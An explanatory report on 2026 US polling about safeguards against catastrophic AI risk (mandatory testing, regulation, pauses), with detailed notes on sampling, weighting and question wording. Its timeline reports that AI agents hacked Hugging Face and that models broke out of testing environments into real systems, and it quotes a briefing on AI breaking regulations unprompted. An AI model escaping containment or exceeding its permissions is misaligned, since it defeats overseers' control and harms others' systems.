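# Public Opinion on Safeguards Against Catastrophic AI Risk, Compared with What Frontier Developers Do

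## What is being compared, and how opinion on it is measured

Since 2023 pollsters, mostly in the United States, have asked the public what governments and companies should do to keep artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. They have asked about requiring tests before AI models are released, slowing development and, in some cases, halting it. Over the same years the companies that build the most capable models have published policies, called safety frameworks, on how they look for dangers and what they do when they find them. Comparing the two takes some care because pollsters ask in everyday words, often about AI in general, while the companies write for specialists about particular models.

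### Risks, capabilities and safeguards

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass casualties or to a lasting loss of human control. For example, a terrorist group could make and release a deadly virus with a chatbot's help, or a system could act on its own and nobody could shut it down. The term doesn't cover job losses, false news or the electricity use of data centres, but pollsters often ask about them in the same questionnaire. A respondent who says they are worried about AI may therefore have any of these in mind.

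Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The term does not cover firms that only build products using these companies' models.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, and a safeguard is any measure meant to prevent that harm. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, a capability that helps both people who repair software and people who break into it. As a safeguard, Anthropic restricted the model to a vetted group of partners working on defence, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey report from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that polls Americans on AI. Other safeguards range from testing a model before customers can use it to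 stopping development altogether.

### Four questions about strictness

Anthropic itself decided to restrict Mythos. That might seem strict to someone who cares most about keeping the model away from attackers, but not to someone who wants an outside authority to decide. "Stricter" covers at least four separate questions, and the June 2026 survey questionnaire, published as the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), has wording relevant to each.

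- What is required? One option in the survey would oblige developers to build in protections against extreme risks, among them the use of AI to create bioweapons and the evasion of human control by AI. Other items are narrower, such as stronger cybersecurity to keep foreign governments from obtaining the technology.
- Who checks? Under "company-led" standards in the survey, developers judge their own compliance. Under "government-led" standards, federal officials set the rules and do the judging. Independent assessors, whom the developer does not employ, are a further possibility.
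- Is it binding? The survey contrasts a review that companies may choose to undergo with one they must pass through before release. A binding rule is one that a court, regulator or other outside body can enforce. A developer can rewrite a promise.
- What would make development stop? One item would have companies hold off building systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Another would outlaw more powerful systems until research proves them safe. The Institute labels that option a "ban", though a halt with a condition for lifting it is closer to a pause.

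The answers can differ. For example, a developer may run demanding tests but judge the results itself, and a voter may want mandatory government testing but oppose any halt to development. Delaying the release of a finished model is also a much smaller step than stopping work on the next one.

### How pollsters find their respondents

Pollsters usually interview one or two thousand people to estimate what more than 260 million American adults think. The way they recruit those people affects the accuracy of the estimate at least as much as the sample size does.

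In a probability sample, chance decides whom the pollster invites. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Pew draws random home addresses from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and posts a letter and a small payment to each. The adult with the next birthday may then join a standing panel, whose members answer surveys online or by telephone for $5 to $15 per survey. In February 2026, 5,119 people took part, 87% of the panel members Pew approached. But the response rate was only 3% after accounting for the majority of households that never join and the members who drop out. Pew can't control who accepts its invitations, so it corrects for the resulting differences afterwards as well as it can.

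In an opt-in panel, by contrast, people volunteer after seeing an advertisement or a website that offers rewards for surveys. The method is quick. The AI Policy Institute gathered its 1,007 likely voters in two days, through panels from a marketplace called Cint Exchange. But opt-in panels are less accurate on average. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares the answers that three samples of each kind gave to the same questions in 2021 with 28 facts known from official data, such as smoking rates. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples did better on voter turnout, which the probability panels overstated by 8 or 9 points because politically engaged people are more likely to join them. Polls about AI can't be checked this way because there is no official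 record of what people think about it. An error of six points could erase a majority of 53%, but not one of 80%.

Some people on opt-in panels click through surveys for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested ways of catching them among 11,114 respondents. Four questions had only one believable answer, and 18% of the sample failed at least one of them; 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Removing the people who failed cut the share who answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen unrelated questions from 7% to 1%, though other signs of careless answering improved less. The AI Policy Institute also used attention checks and gave less weight to people who failed them. A newer worry, which Pew Research Center warned about in May 2026, is that some people use AI to fake survey responses at scale.

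### Weighting and the margin of error

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If young men make up 10% of adults but only 5% of a sample, each young man's answer counts double. The AI Policy Institute weighted its respondents by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote.

The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the truth because the pollster happened to reach these people and not others. As Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains, a margin of 3 points at the usual 95% confidence level means that about 95 of 100 identical surveys would land within 3 points of the true figure. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the formula is:

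margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of people polled and p is the share giving a particular answer. Pollsters normally set p at one half, which gives the widest margin. With n = 1,007, the margin is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute reported a margin of 4.2 points.

Weighting can account for a gap of that size. If fifty young men are weighted to count as a hundred, an unusual fifty shifts the total as much as an unusual hundred would, and small groups are more often unusual. The more unequal the weights, the more the result depends on a few people. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance, and the margin of error grows with its square root. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability survey of 1,320 adults, reports a design effect of 1.67. Multiplying the simple margin of 2.7 points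 by the square root of 1.67 gives the 3.5 points that the centre reports.

The Institute's margin of error of 4.2 points implies a design effect of about 1.85, which gives its survey the precision of a simple random sample of roughly 540 people. This is an inference, because the Institute does not explain how it calculated the margin. Giving less weight to people who failed attention checks would have made the weights more unequal, and Pew Research Center has found that weighting on more variables usually widens the margin.

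Other polls vary in the same way. *AI Principles* (2026), a survey for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had almost the same number of respondents and a margin of error of 4.7 points. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) had slightly more respondents and a margin of 3.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a margin of 2.9 points for a probability sample of 2,140 people, interviewed for the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The last column below gives approximate values calculated from the reported margins.

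| Survey (2026) | Sample | People | Simple margin | Reported margin | Simple random sample of equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | probability | 5,119 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3,750 |
| Labow, September | probability | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1,140 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | probability | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 790 |
| AI Policy Institute, 18 June | online | 1,023 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 630 |
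| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | opt-in | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 540 |
| FLI, February | web panels | 1,004 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 430 |

The formula behind the margins of error in the opt-in rows assumes random selection, but the respondents in those samples volunteered. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the disclosure rules of the American pollsters' professional association, allow a precision figure for such a sample only with a detailed description of the statistical model behind it. The AI Policy Institute published its margin of 4.2 points without that description, so the figure is best read as a rough minimum.

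The margin of error is wider for a subgroup than for the full sample. The Institute's June survey included about 339 Republicans, for whom the same design effect would give a margin of about 7 points, so a five-point gap between the parties could easily be due to chance. Comparisons over time are also less precise than a single poll. When two separate polls each have a margin of 3.5 points, the margin on the change between them is about 5 points.

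A poll's margin of error does not cover every kind of error. Some people have no internet access, and others never answer surveys. Respondents may misread a question or give the answer that sounds respectable. Pollsters who report on "likely voters" also have to guess who will vote. Election polls give some idea of the total error, because they can be compared with the results. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris checked 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, when 5% should have, and Morris puts the real uncertainty at roughly twice the reported figure. Polls on policy questions have no results to be compared with, and wording probably matters more on a subject as unfamiliar as AI than in a choice between two known candidates.

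### How pollsters put the question

The simplest format names one proposal and asks whether people support or oppose it. The AI Policy Institute asked about a formal safety review of advanced models this way, after giving a sentence of argument from each side. A similar format asks people to agree or disagree with a statement, such as "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". That item mentioned no drawbacks or opposing argument, which makes it easy to agree with. The format also counts people who agree with every statement as supporters. If 7% of the sample agrees with anything and 60% of the remaining respondents sincerely agree, the poll will show 63% agreement. Careless answering on this scale can enlarge a majority, but it cannot turn an even split into 80% agreement.

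A menu question lists several positions, and respondents choose the one closest to their own. On state AI laws, the Institute let people choose between letting states regulate freely, giving them no role, and giving them a role until Congress acts. Pollsters can use menus to identify people with intermediate views, who would have to pick a side in a yes-or-no question. But the pollster decides what counts as the middle, and inattentive respondents tend to pick options near the top of the list.

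In a forced choice, respondents pick between two stated alternatives, such as safety rules for developers or no regulation. This shows their priorities, but the result depends heavily on the other option, and someone who picks safety rules over no regulation may not like the rules much. The Institute's forced choices also offered "not sure", so respondents could avoid picking either alternative.

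Who writes the questions matters in all of these formats. The AI Policy Institute wrote and ran its own survey. It reports that YouGov, a large commercial pollster, repeated some of its questions word for word in 2023 and got similar answers. This gives some reassurance about the panel, but because the wording was identical, the comparison can't show whether the wording influenced the answers.

### What respondents had been hearing

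People answered these polls while AI was in the news, and some of the news was about the very proposals in the questions.

- March 2023: in the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Pollsters put the sentence to American voters that July and 70% agreed, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.
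- October 2025: signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos.
- July 2026: OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that summer that models had broken out of testing environments and reached real computer systems, as Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, recounts.
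- September 2026: the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI's own builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had issued warnings of their own days earlier.

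Two national polls followed within three weeks of Coxon's resignation. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. The survey that Labow describes ran from 24 to 28 September. Both ended just before President Trump announced on 29 September that AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety measures in place of new federal rules, so respondents had heard the warnings but did not yet know about the agreement.

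## Polls on safety rules and mandatory testing

In April and May 2025, more than a year before those warnings, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works to keep the United States ahead in technology, asked a national sample of Americans to choose between safety rules and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

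### Rules at the price of speed

Two features of Gallup's wording probably raised support for safety rules. The question joined AI safety with data security, so someone worried about stolen bank details had a reason to choose the rules without thinking of catastrophes. The word "maintain" also implies that rules already exist, which makes the alternative sound like removing a protection. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

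In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 85% thought a global competition for the best AI had already begun. Since 80% wanted the safety rules, at least 59% of the sample must have wanted both the rules and a US lead.

Other pollsters have asked people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of other countries. In December 2025 Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a similar preference among 1,741 registered voters in February 2026. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted online from 17 to 20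 September 2026, in which 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. A week later, Quinnipiac found that 81% put safety before innovation.

In every poll that gives a number, between 73% and 81% of respondents favor safety, while 9% to 23% favor the alternative. Gallup's 9% is the outlier, and the wording may explain it. Gallup offered speed for its own sake and let people say they were unsure, while Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos offered a lead over rival countries, which is more attractive.

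In the September 2026 AP-NORC survey, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). For someone who holds that view, the slowdown in Gallup's question is a second benefit rather than a sacrifice. The AP-NORC survey also asked how important various government tasks were. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while about half said so of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could rate every task equally high, so the gap is some evidence of their priorities.

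Gallup and SCSP ran a second survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), gives no new figure for the choice between rules and speed. It reports that 68% of adults now call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025, and that trust in the technology is still low and largely unchanged. The 80% figure therefore reflects opinion in early 2025, when few people had heard of AI agents breaking into other companies' computers.

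### Who should write the rules and who should test

In the 2025 survey, 97% of adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to some rules. They agreed much less on who should write them: 54% named the US government, 53% said companies should draw up a shared set, and 16% would let each company make its own. These shares total 123%, so some people must have chosen more than one answer. Those who chose both the government and shared company rules may have wanted government rules that build on industry standards, or may have been happy with either.

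Preferences were clearer on who should test AI systems. According to Vigers and Lall, 72% wanted independent experts to test and evaluate the systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do so, and 37% wanted each company to do so. Far more people would let a company test its own systems than would let it write its own rules. Some respondents will have chosen both company and outside testing, since the two are compatible.

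In the Fox News poll, voters had to name a single overseer. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. Industry lobbyists and supporters of regulation could both cite this result truthfully, since the industry was the most popular single choice but 61% chose some part of government.

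Confidence in AI companies looked weak by September 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange describes, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Neither question matches the one Fox News asked, so the two polls can't establish that opinion changed between them.

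### Support for particular safeguards

Gallup asked about rules in general, while Verasight, a commercial pollster, asked about specific ones in a survey it paid for itself. It interviewed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 and published the results in July, reporting a margin of error of 2.8 points. Verasight finds some of its panel members through random postal addresses and random text messages, and others through targeted online recruitment.

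Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports how strongly survey respondents supported or opposed several AI regulations. In the survey, 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems (55% strongly), and 11% opposed it. The same share, 89%, supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment (53% strongly). Fewer, 80%, supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk (45% strongly).

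People could support or oppose the disclosure rule, strongly or otherwise, but the results show no neutral answer and no "not sure". Other questions in the survey did offer a way out, and many people took it:

- When the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say and 16% the companies. Another 35% were not sure.
- Asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge if a particular model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% Anthropic. The remaining 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation.

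The 89% probably includes many people who had no opinion on safety testing until Verasight described it to them and who then found it reasonable. The lower figure of 49% reflects uncertainty more than resistance. Of the people who took a side on the final say, 75% sided with the government, which is close to the 80% who would let it block a risky system.

Verasight also asked about the regulations AI companies have proposed for their industry. Of those polled, 43% said the proposals are designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% said mainly to protect the public, and 15% said both equally. A third did not know. The answers about benefiting the companies and protecting the public each came with a short explanation, for instance that companies shape rules to favour themselves, so some respondents may have been reacting to an argument they had just read. Still, a company that publishes its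 own safety policy can expect several times as many people to suspect its motives as to trust them.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested whether support holds after people hear opposing arguments. It surveyed 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing, then arguments for and against each proposal before judging it. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material. According to the questionnaire, respondents read in the briefing that AI programs had already given false information, broken regulations without being told to, and treated some groups unfairly (Program for Public Consultation, 2025).

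Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 59% to 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that "being so cautious will hurt innovation". The arguments in favour convinced 77% to 84%. In the end, 79% supported a government test that AI programs must pass before use, compared with 81% in a March 2024 survey. Government audits of programs already in use had 78% support, and 74% supported requiring companies to disclose, on request, how they had trained these programs.

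This is better evidence of considered support than answers to a bare question, but it concerns a different danger. The proposal covered programs that make decisions about people's health care, loans, jobs or welfare. The test would check for legal violations, bias and security weaknesses, not bioweapons or loss of control. The survey does show that most Americans accept compulsory government testing of software in principle, even after hearing that it could slow the industry down.

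### Regulation in general

Support is usually lower when pollsters ask about "regulation" without describing a particular rule. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 68% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety and 61% to ensure economic stability. In a Vanderbilt University poll of 1,032 adults in February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*). Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported in September 2026 that nearly two-thirds of voters supported government regulation. Smeltz and El Baz's *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* describes a June 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos in which only a plurality favoured greater regulation.

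The gap of 20 or 30 points between these results and Verasight's has at least two plausible explanations. The first is that a safety test for the most powerful systems addresses a specific problem and would apply to a few large companies, while "regulation" leaves people to imagine the rules, and some will think of paperwork or of limits on tools they use. The second is the choice of answers offered. The Annenberg Public Policy Center let people say that the government had done about the right amount, and 26% did so in February and March 2026, while 65% said it had done too little.

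Another Reuters/Ipsos poll, this time of registered voters, ran for six days and ended on 5 October 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Interviewing therefore began the day after President Trump announced the companies' voluntary safety measures. Even after the announcement, 57% said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or not seriously at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. A third of Republicans shared the criticism of the administration. The poll can't show how many respondents had heard of the agreement.

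International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in the same poll supported stricter government rules. Fear of catastrophe is only one possible reason for that support. While 62% feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, 84% saw it as a threat to American workers, a larger share than for foreign competition for jobs (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%).

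We can't assume that the American figures apply to Britain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, groups Europe with North America as regions where people expect less of AI and are more sceptical of it. People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most inclined to trust their own governments to regulate it. British voters might therefore answer much as Americans do, but regional attitudes to AI are weak evidence of how they would judge mandatory testing.

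### Polls from campaigning organisations

Some of the most widely circulated poll figures in Washington come from groups that want the policies they ask about. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, had the polling company Morning Consult interview 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May 2026. In the week ARI released the results, it also wrote to the White House to recommend mandatory testing of frontier models for cyberattack and weapons risks, according to its press release, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* (Rocco).

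Americans for Responsible Innovation published the full questionnaire as its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). When asked which approach to oversight they preferred, 71% of respondents chose independent security testing "required by law for the most advanced AI systems", 17% chose voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% chose no testing standards. Separately, 85% supported independent audits, and 81% would let the federal government delay a new system's release if national security experts found that it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat.

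The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a think tank concerned with marriage and children, polled 1,000 Americans with YouGov on 7 May 2026 about a White House proposal to vet AI systems for safety before their release. IFS's *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 82% supported the proposal, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. IFS opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and had surveyed voters on that question three times in 2025, according to *The Artificial Politics of AI* (IFS, 2026).

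The most closely comparable polls show little sign that these sponsors get more favourable answers than pollsters with no stake in the policy.

| Proposal | Campaigning sponsor | Unaffiliated pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit or review | Americans for Responsible Innovation: 85% of Republican voters | Verasight: 89% of adults |
| Government power to hold back a risky system | Americans for Responsible Innovation: 81% of Republican voters | Verasight: 80% of adults |
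| Government check before release or use | Institute for Family Studies: 82% of voters | Program for Public Consultation: 79% of adults |

These polls are only roughly comparable. ARI polled only Republicans, and the Maryland survey asked about decision-making programs. If Republicans are less keen on AI rules than other people, as the October Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests, ARI's figures should be somewhat lower than Verasight's, but its figure for blocking a system is not. Still, the differences between the polls are small compared with the gap of 20 or 30 points between support for a specific proposal and support for "regulation" in general. SCSP's survey with Gallup adds some support, because SCSP's interest is in American technological leadership and the survey still found 80% in favor of safety rules.

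Sponsorship shows more clearly in the choice and wording of questions. One ARI item asked how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half of respondents chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for new medicines, and 41% said the government must approve systems as safe before release. The only other answer was "neither". People who wanted voluntary testing or a lighter kind of review had no option for it, so the 91% total for government vetting means little. The three-way question in which 71% chose testing by law is much more useful because its alternatives are positions people actually hold, though it also had no "not sure" option. On a comparable AI Policy Institute question, likely voters of all parties favored required over voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

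ARI also invoked politicians its respondents were likely to trust. When told that President Trump was considering government tests of advanced AI, 77% supported the plan. Another question offered a choice between a quotation from David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, about letting the private sector "cook", and one from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about making sure "that things stay safe". Respondents preferred Bessent's by 71% to 12%, but few people would choose Sacks's phrase over Bessent's on any subject.

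The May 2026 IFS poll gives some idea of how much naming a president can change support for a policy. When the question presented vetting as a White House proposal, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported it. The two groups were equally supportive in two questions about testing for national security and family well-being that did not mention the White House. Republicans believed at the time that Trump was about to introduce the vetting they supported. Five months later, after he had settled for voluntary measures, the Reuters/Ipsos poll found support for stricter regulation 19 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. The questions differ, so party loyalty may explain only part of the reversal.

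### Agreement bias and intensity

Nearly all of the highest figures come from questions that present a single proposal and ask for a reaction. Such questions are prone to agreement bias, the tendency to say yes regardless of content. Agreeing takes less effort than finding an objection, and it feels polite. Respondents may also assume that a proposal in a professional survey must be sensible. Some statements are also hard to disagree with. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that an overwhelming majority in a 2018 American survey agreed that AI and robots need careful management.

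The arithmetic is the same as for careless answers. If a share a of the sample says yes to anything and a share s of the rest sincerely supports the proposal, the poll will show:

observed support = a + (1 − a) × s

If the public is evenly divided (s is one half), the share of respondents who would have to agree automatically to produce the observed support is twice that support minus one. Automatic agreement by 12% would be enough to explain the 56% of Democrats who favoured regulation in the Vanderbilt poll. Verasight's 89% would require 78%, which is not credible. Even if a third of Verasight's respondents had said yes without thinking, about 84% of the others would still have to support disclosure to produce the result. The majorities for testing and disclosure are therefore real, though their exact size is doubtful.

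The same 750 people answered ARI's questions in several formats, so their answers can be roughly checked against each other. 82% agreed that "Big Tech companies" should not be allowed to police themselves. Asked to choose among three approaches to testing, 29% picked one of the two that involved no legal requirement. At least 11% of the sample must therefore have agreed with the statement but not chosen legally required testing. Some may have had a consistent reason, such as preferring pressure from customers or insurers, but others had probably agreed with the statement without much thought.

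In the Maryland survey, at least 59% of respondents found each argument against regulation convincing, and at least 77% found each argument in favour convincing, so at least 36% must have been convinced by both arguments in any opposing pair. These people may have been honestly weighing a hard question, but a poll that showed them only one of the two arguments would have recorded their agreement and missed their doubts.

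None of this measures how much people care. Someone who worries about untested AI models and someone who first heard of safety testing a minute ago count equally towards the 89%. Verasight's respondents also had little reason to refuse the proposals, because the survey did not mention that a review might delay a useful medical tool, raise subscription fees or require a new federal agency. The strength of people's answers is a better guide, although respondents give up nothing by choosing "strongly" or "extremely" either. About half answered "strongly": 55% for disclosure, 53% for independent review, and 50% for audits among ARI's Republicans. This share also varies more between groups, from 47% of adults under 30 to 63% of those aged 65 and over on disclosure. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 40% of registered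 voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent.

Questions without trade-offs also don't show which safeguards people want most. IFS found that 88% favoured evaluating AI systems for national security and 87% for their effect on children and families. It then listed 11 kinds of harm, from threats to national security to scams, and strong majorities wanted tests for every one. Respondents didn't have to choose between tests. If a testing agency had enough staff to examine a new model for bioweapons knowledge or for its effects on teenagers, but not both, these answers wouldn't help it choose.

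## Polls on slowing, pausing or banning advanced AI

The safety tests described in these surveys would not limit how fast a developer builds its next model. Pollsters have also asked about the speed of development. News reports often merge three different opinions: that AI is moving too fast, that companies should slow it down, and that they should stop. In two national polls from late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, but only 30% chose stopping.

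### Whether AI is moving too fast

Pollsters usually ask whether AI is advancing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that in February 2026, 63% thought it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. YouGov asked similar questions in two polls for *The Economist*, and the share who thought AI was advancing too fast was 71% in early May and 65% three weeks later. In the AP-NORC survey in late September, Labow reports, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that early in the year, about 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI, rather than its development, was moving too fast.

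| Survey (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, early 2026 | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | about 4% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Pew and AP-NORC both used probability samples and found almost the same share saying "too fast", but their other results differ. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC survey took a position. AP-NORC's combined share for "about right" and "too slow" is 14 points higher than Pew's, which is close to Pew's unsure share. Perhaps people without a firm view tend to choose "about right" or "too slow" when they do give an answer. Opinion may also have changed in the seven months between the surveys.

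The six-point gap between the two YouGov polls is harder to explain. YouGov draws these samples from its opt-in panel, and a July poll in the same series had 1,559 respondents. Chance alone would rarely produce a six-point gap between two polls of that size. The wording may be responsible, since the questions were similar but not identical. The 71% figure is the highest of the year, and quoting it alone leaves out the lower results.

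*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half thought AI was moving too fast, the lowest figure. The organisation that sponsored the poll had a reason to want a high figure, since Alex Bores launched it after losing a race for Congress in which the AI industry had opposed him.

Democrats' and Republicans' views were much closer in the spring than in the autumn. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the autumn AP-NORC survey, the figures were 76% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders report that by then President Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown because it might help China. Some Republicans may have followed his lead, but the two polls used different samples and questions, so the wider gap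 doesn't prove that they did.

People have many reasons to dislike the pace of AI development. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that job losses, including the driver's own, were the main concern. In YouGov's late-May poll, 41% expected AI's effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely negative, and 17% expected them to be mostly or entirely positive. Only 17% thought AI was already better than humans at thinking and reasoning, while 43% thought it was worse. Many respondents must therefore think AI is advancing too quickly without believing that it already reasons better than humans.

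Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, reports that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. That answer doesn't necessarily mean they want to slow AI down, since someone enthusiastic about the technology could also give it.

### Whether to slow it down

Some pollsters also ask whether AI should slow down. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a March 2026 Ipsos survey in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Nearly the same share call the pace too fast, and respondents may not see much difference between the two questions. The memo also cites an August 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, in which 72% of voters preferred slowing development down.

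Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a forced choice in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted breakthroughs sooner, even if that meant mistakes. The result shows patience more than support for restraining AI development. The question paired slow development with success and fast development with mistakes, so respondents were partly choosing between good and bad products. Someone who only wants a chatbot that gets its facts right would have picked the slow option.

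Other questions present slower development as a drawback. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked adults whether companies that develop AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as the March release, reports that 86% supported this requirement and 9% opposed it. Supporters would accept a slowdown to get the standards, but they might be just as happy with standards that caused no delay.

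Low trust in the leaders of AI companies may explain why respondents want the standards to be independent. In the same poll, 3% had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21% had some, 29% did not have much and 45% had none. Guardrails of some kind were very important to 74% and somewhat important to another 17%.

### A pause as a single proposal

Pollsters began asking about a pause in spring 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. On 14 April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults about AI risk, including a question on pausing certain kinds of AI research. It designed the survey to replicate and extend a recent YouGov poll. Later pollsters have usually asked about a pause that would last until a condition is met, rather than the six months proposed in the letter.

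Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes one such question, which the company put to 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. The pause would cover systems that can outperform humans at most tasks and would last until stronger regulations were in place. The answers were:

- 36% strongly in favour
- 31% somewhat in favour
- 17% not sure
- 11% somewhat opposed
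- 5% strongly opposed

In total, 67% favoured the pause and 16% opposed it. Respondents read that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause, but they read no argument against it. Support was also less intense than for testing rules. In this poll 36% strongly favoured a pause, whereas a year later 55% strongly supported making companies publish their safety tests.

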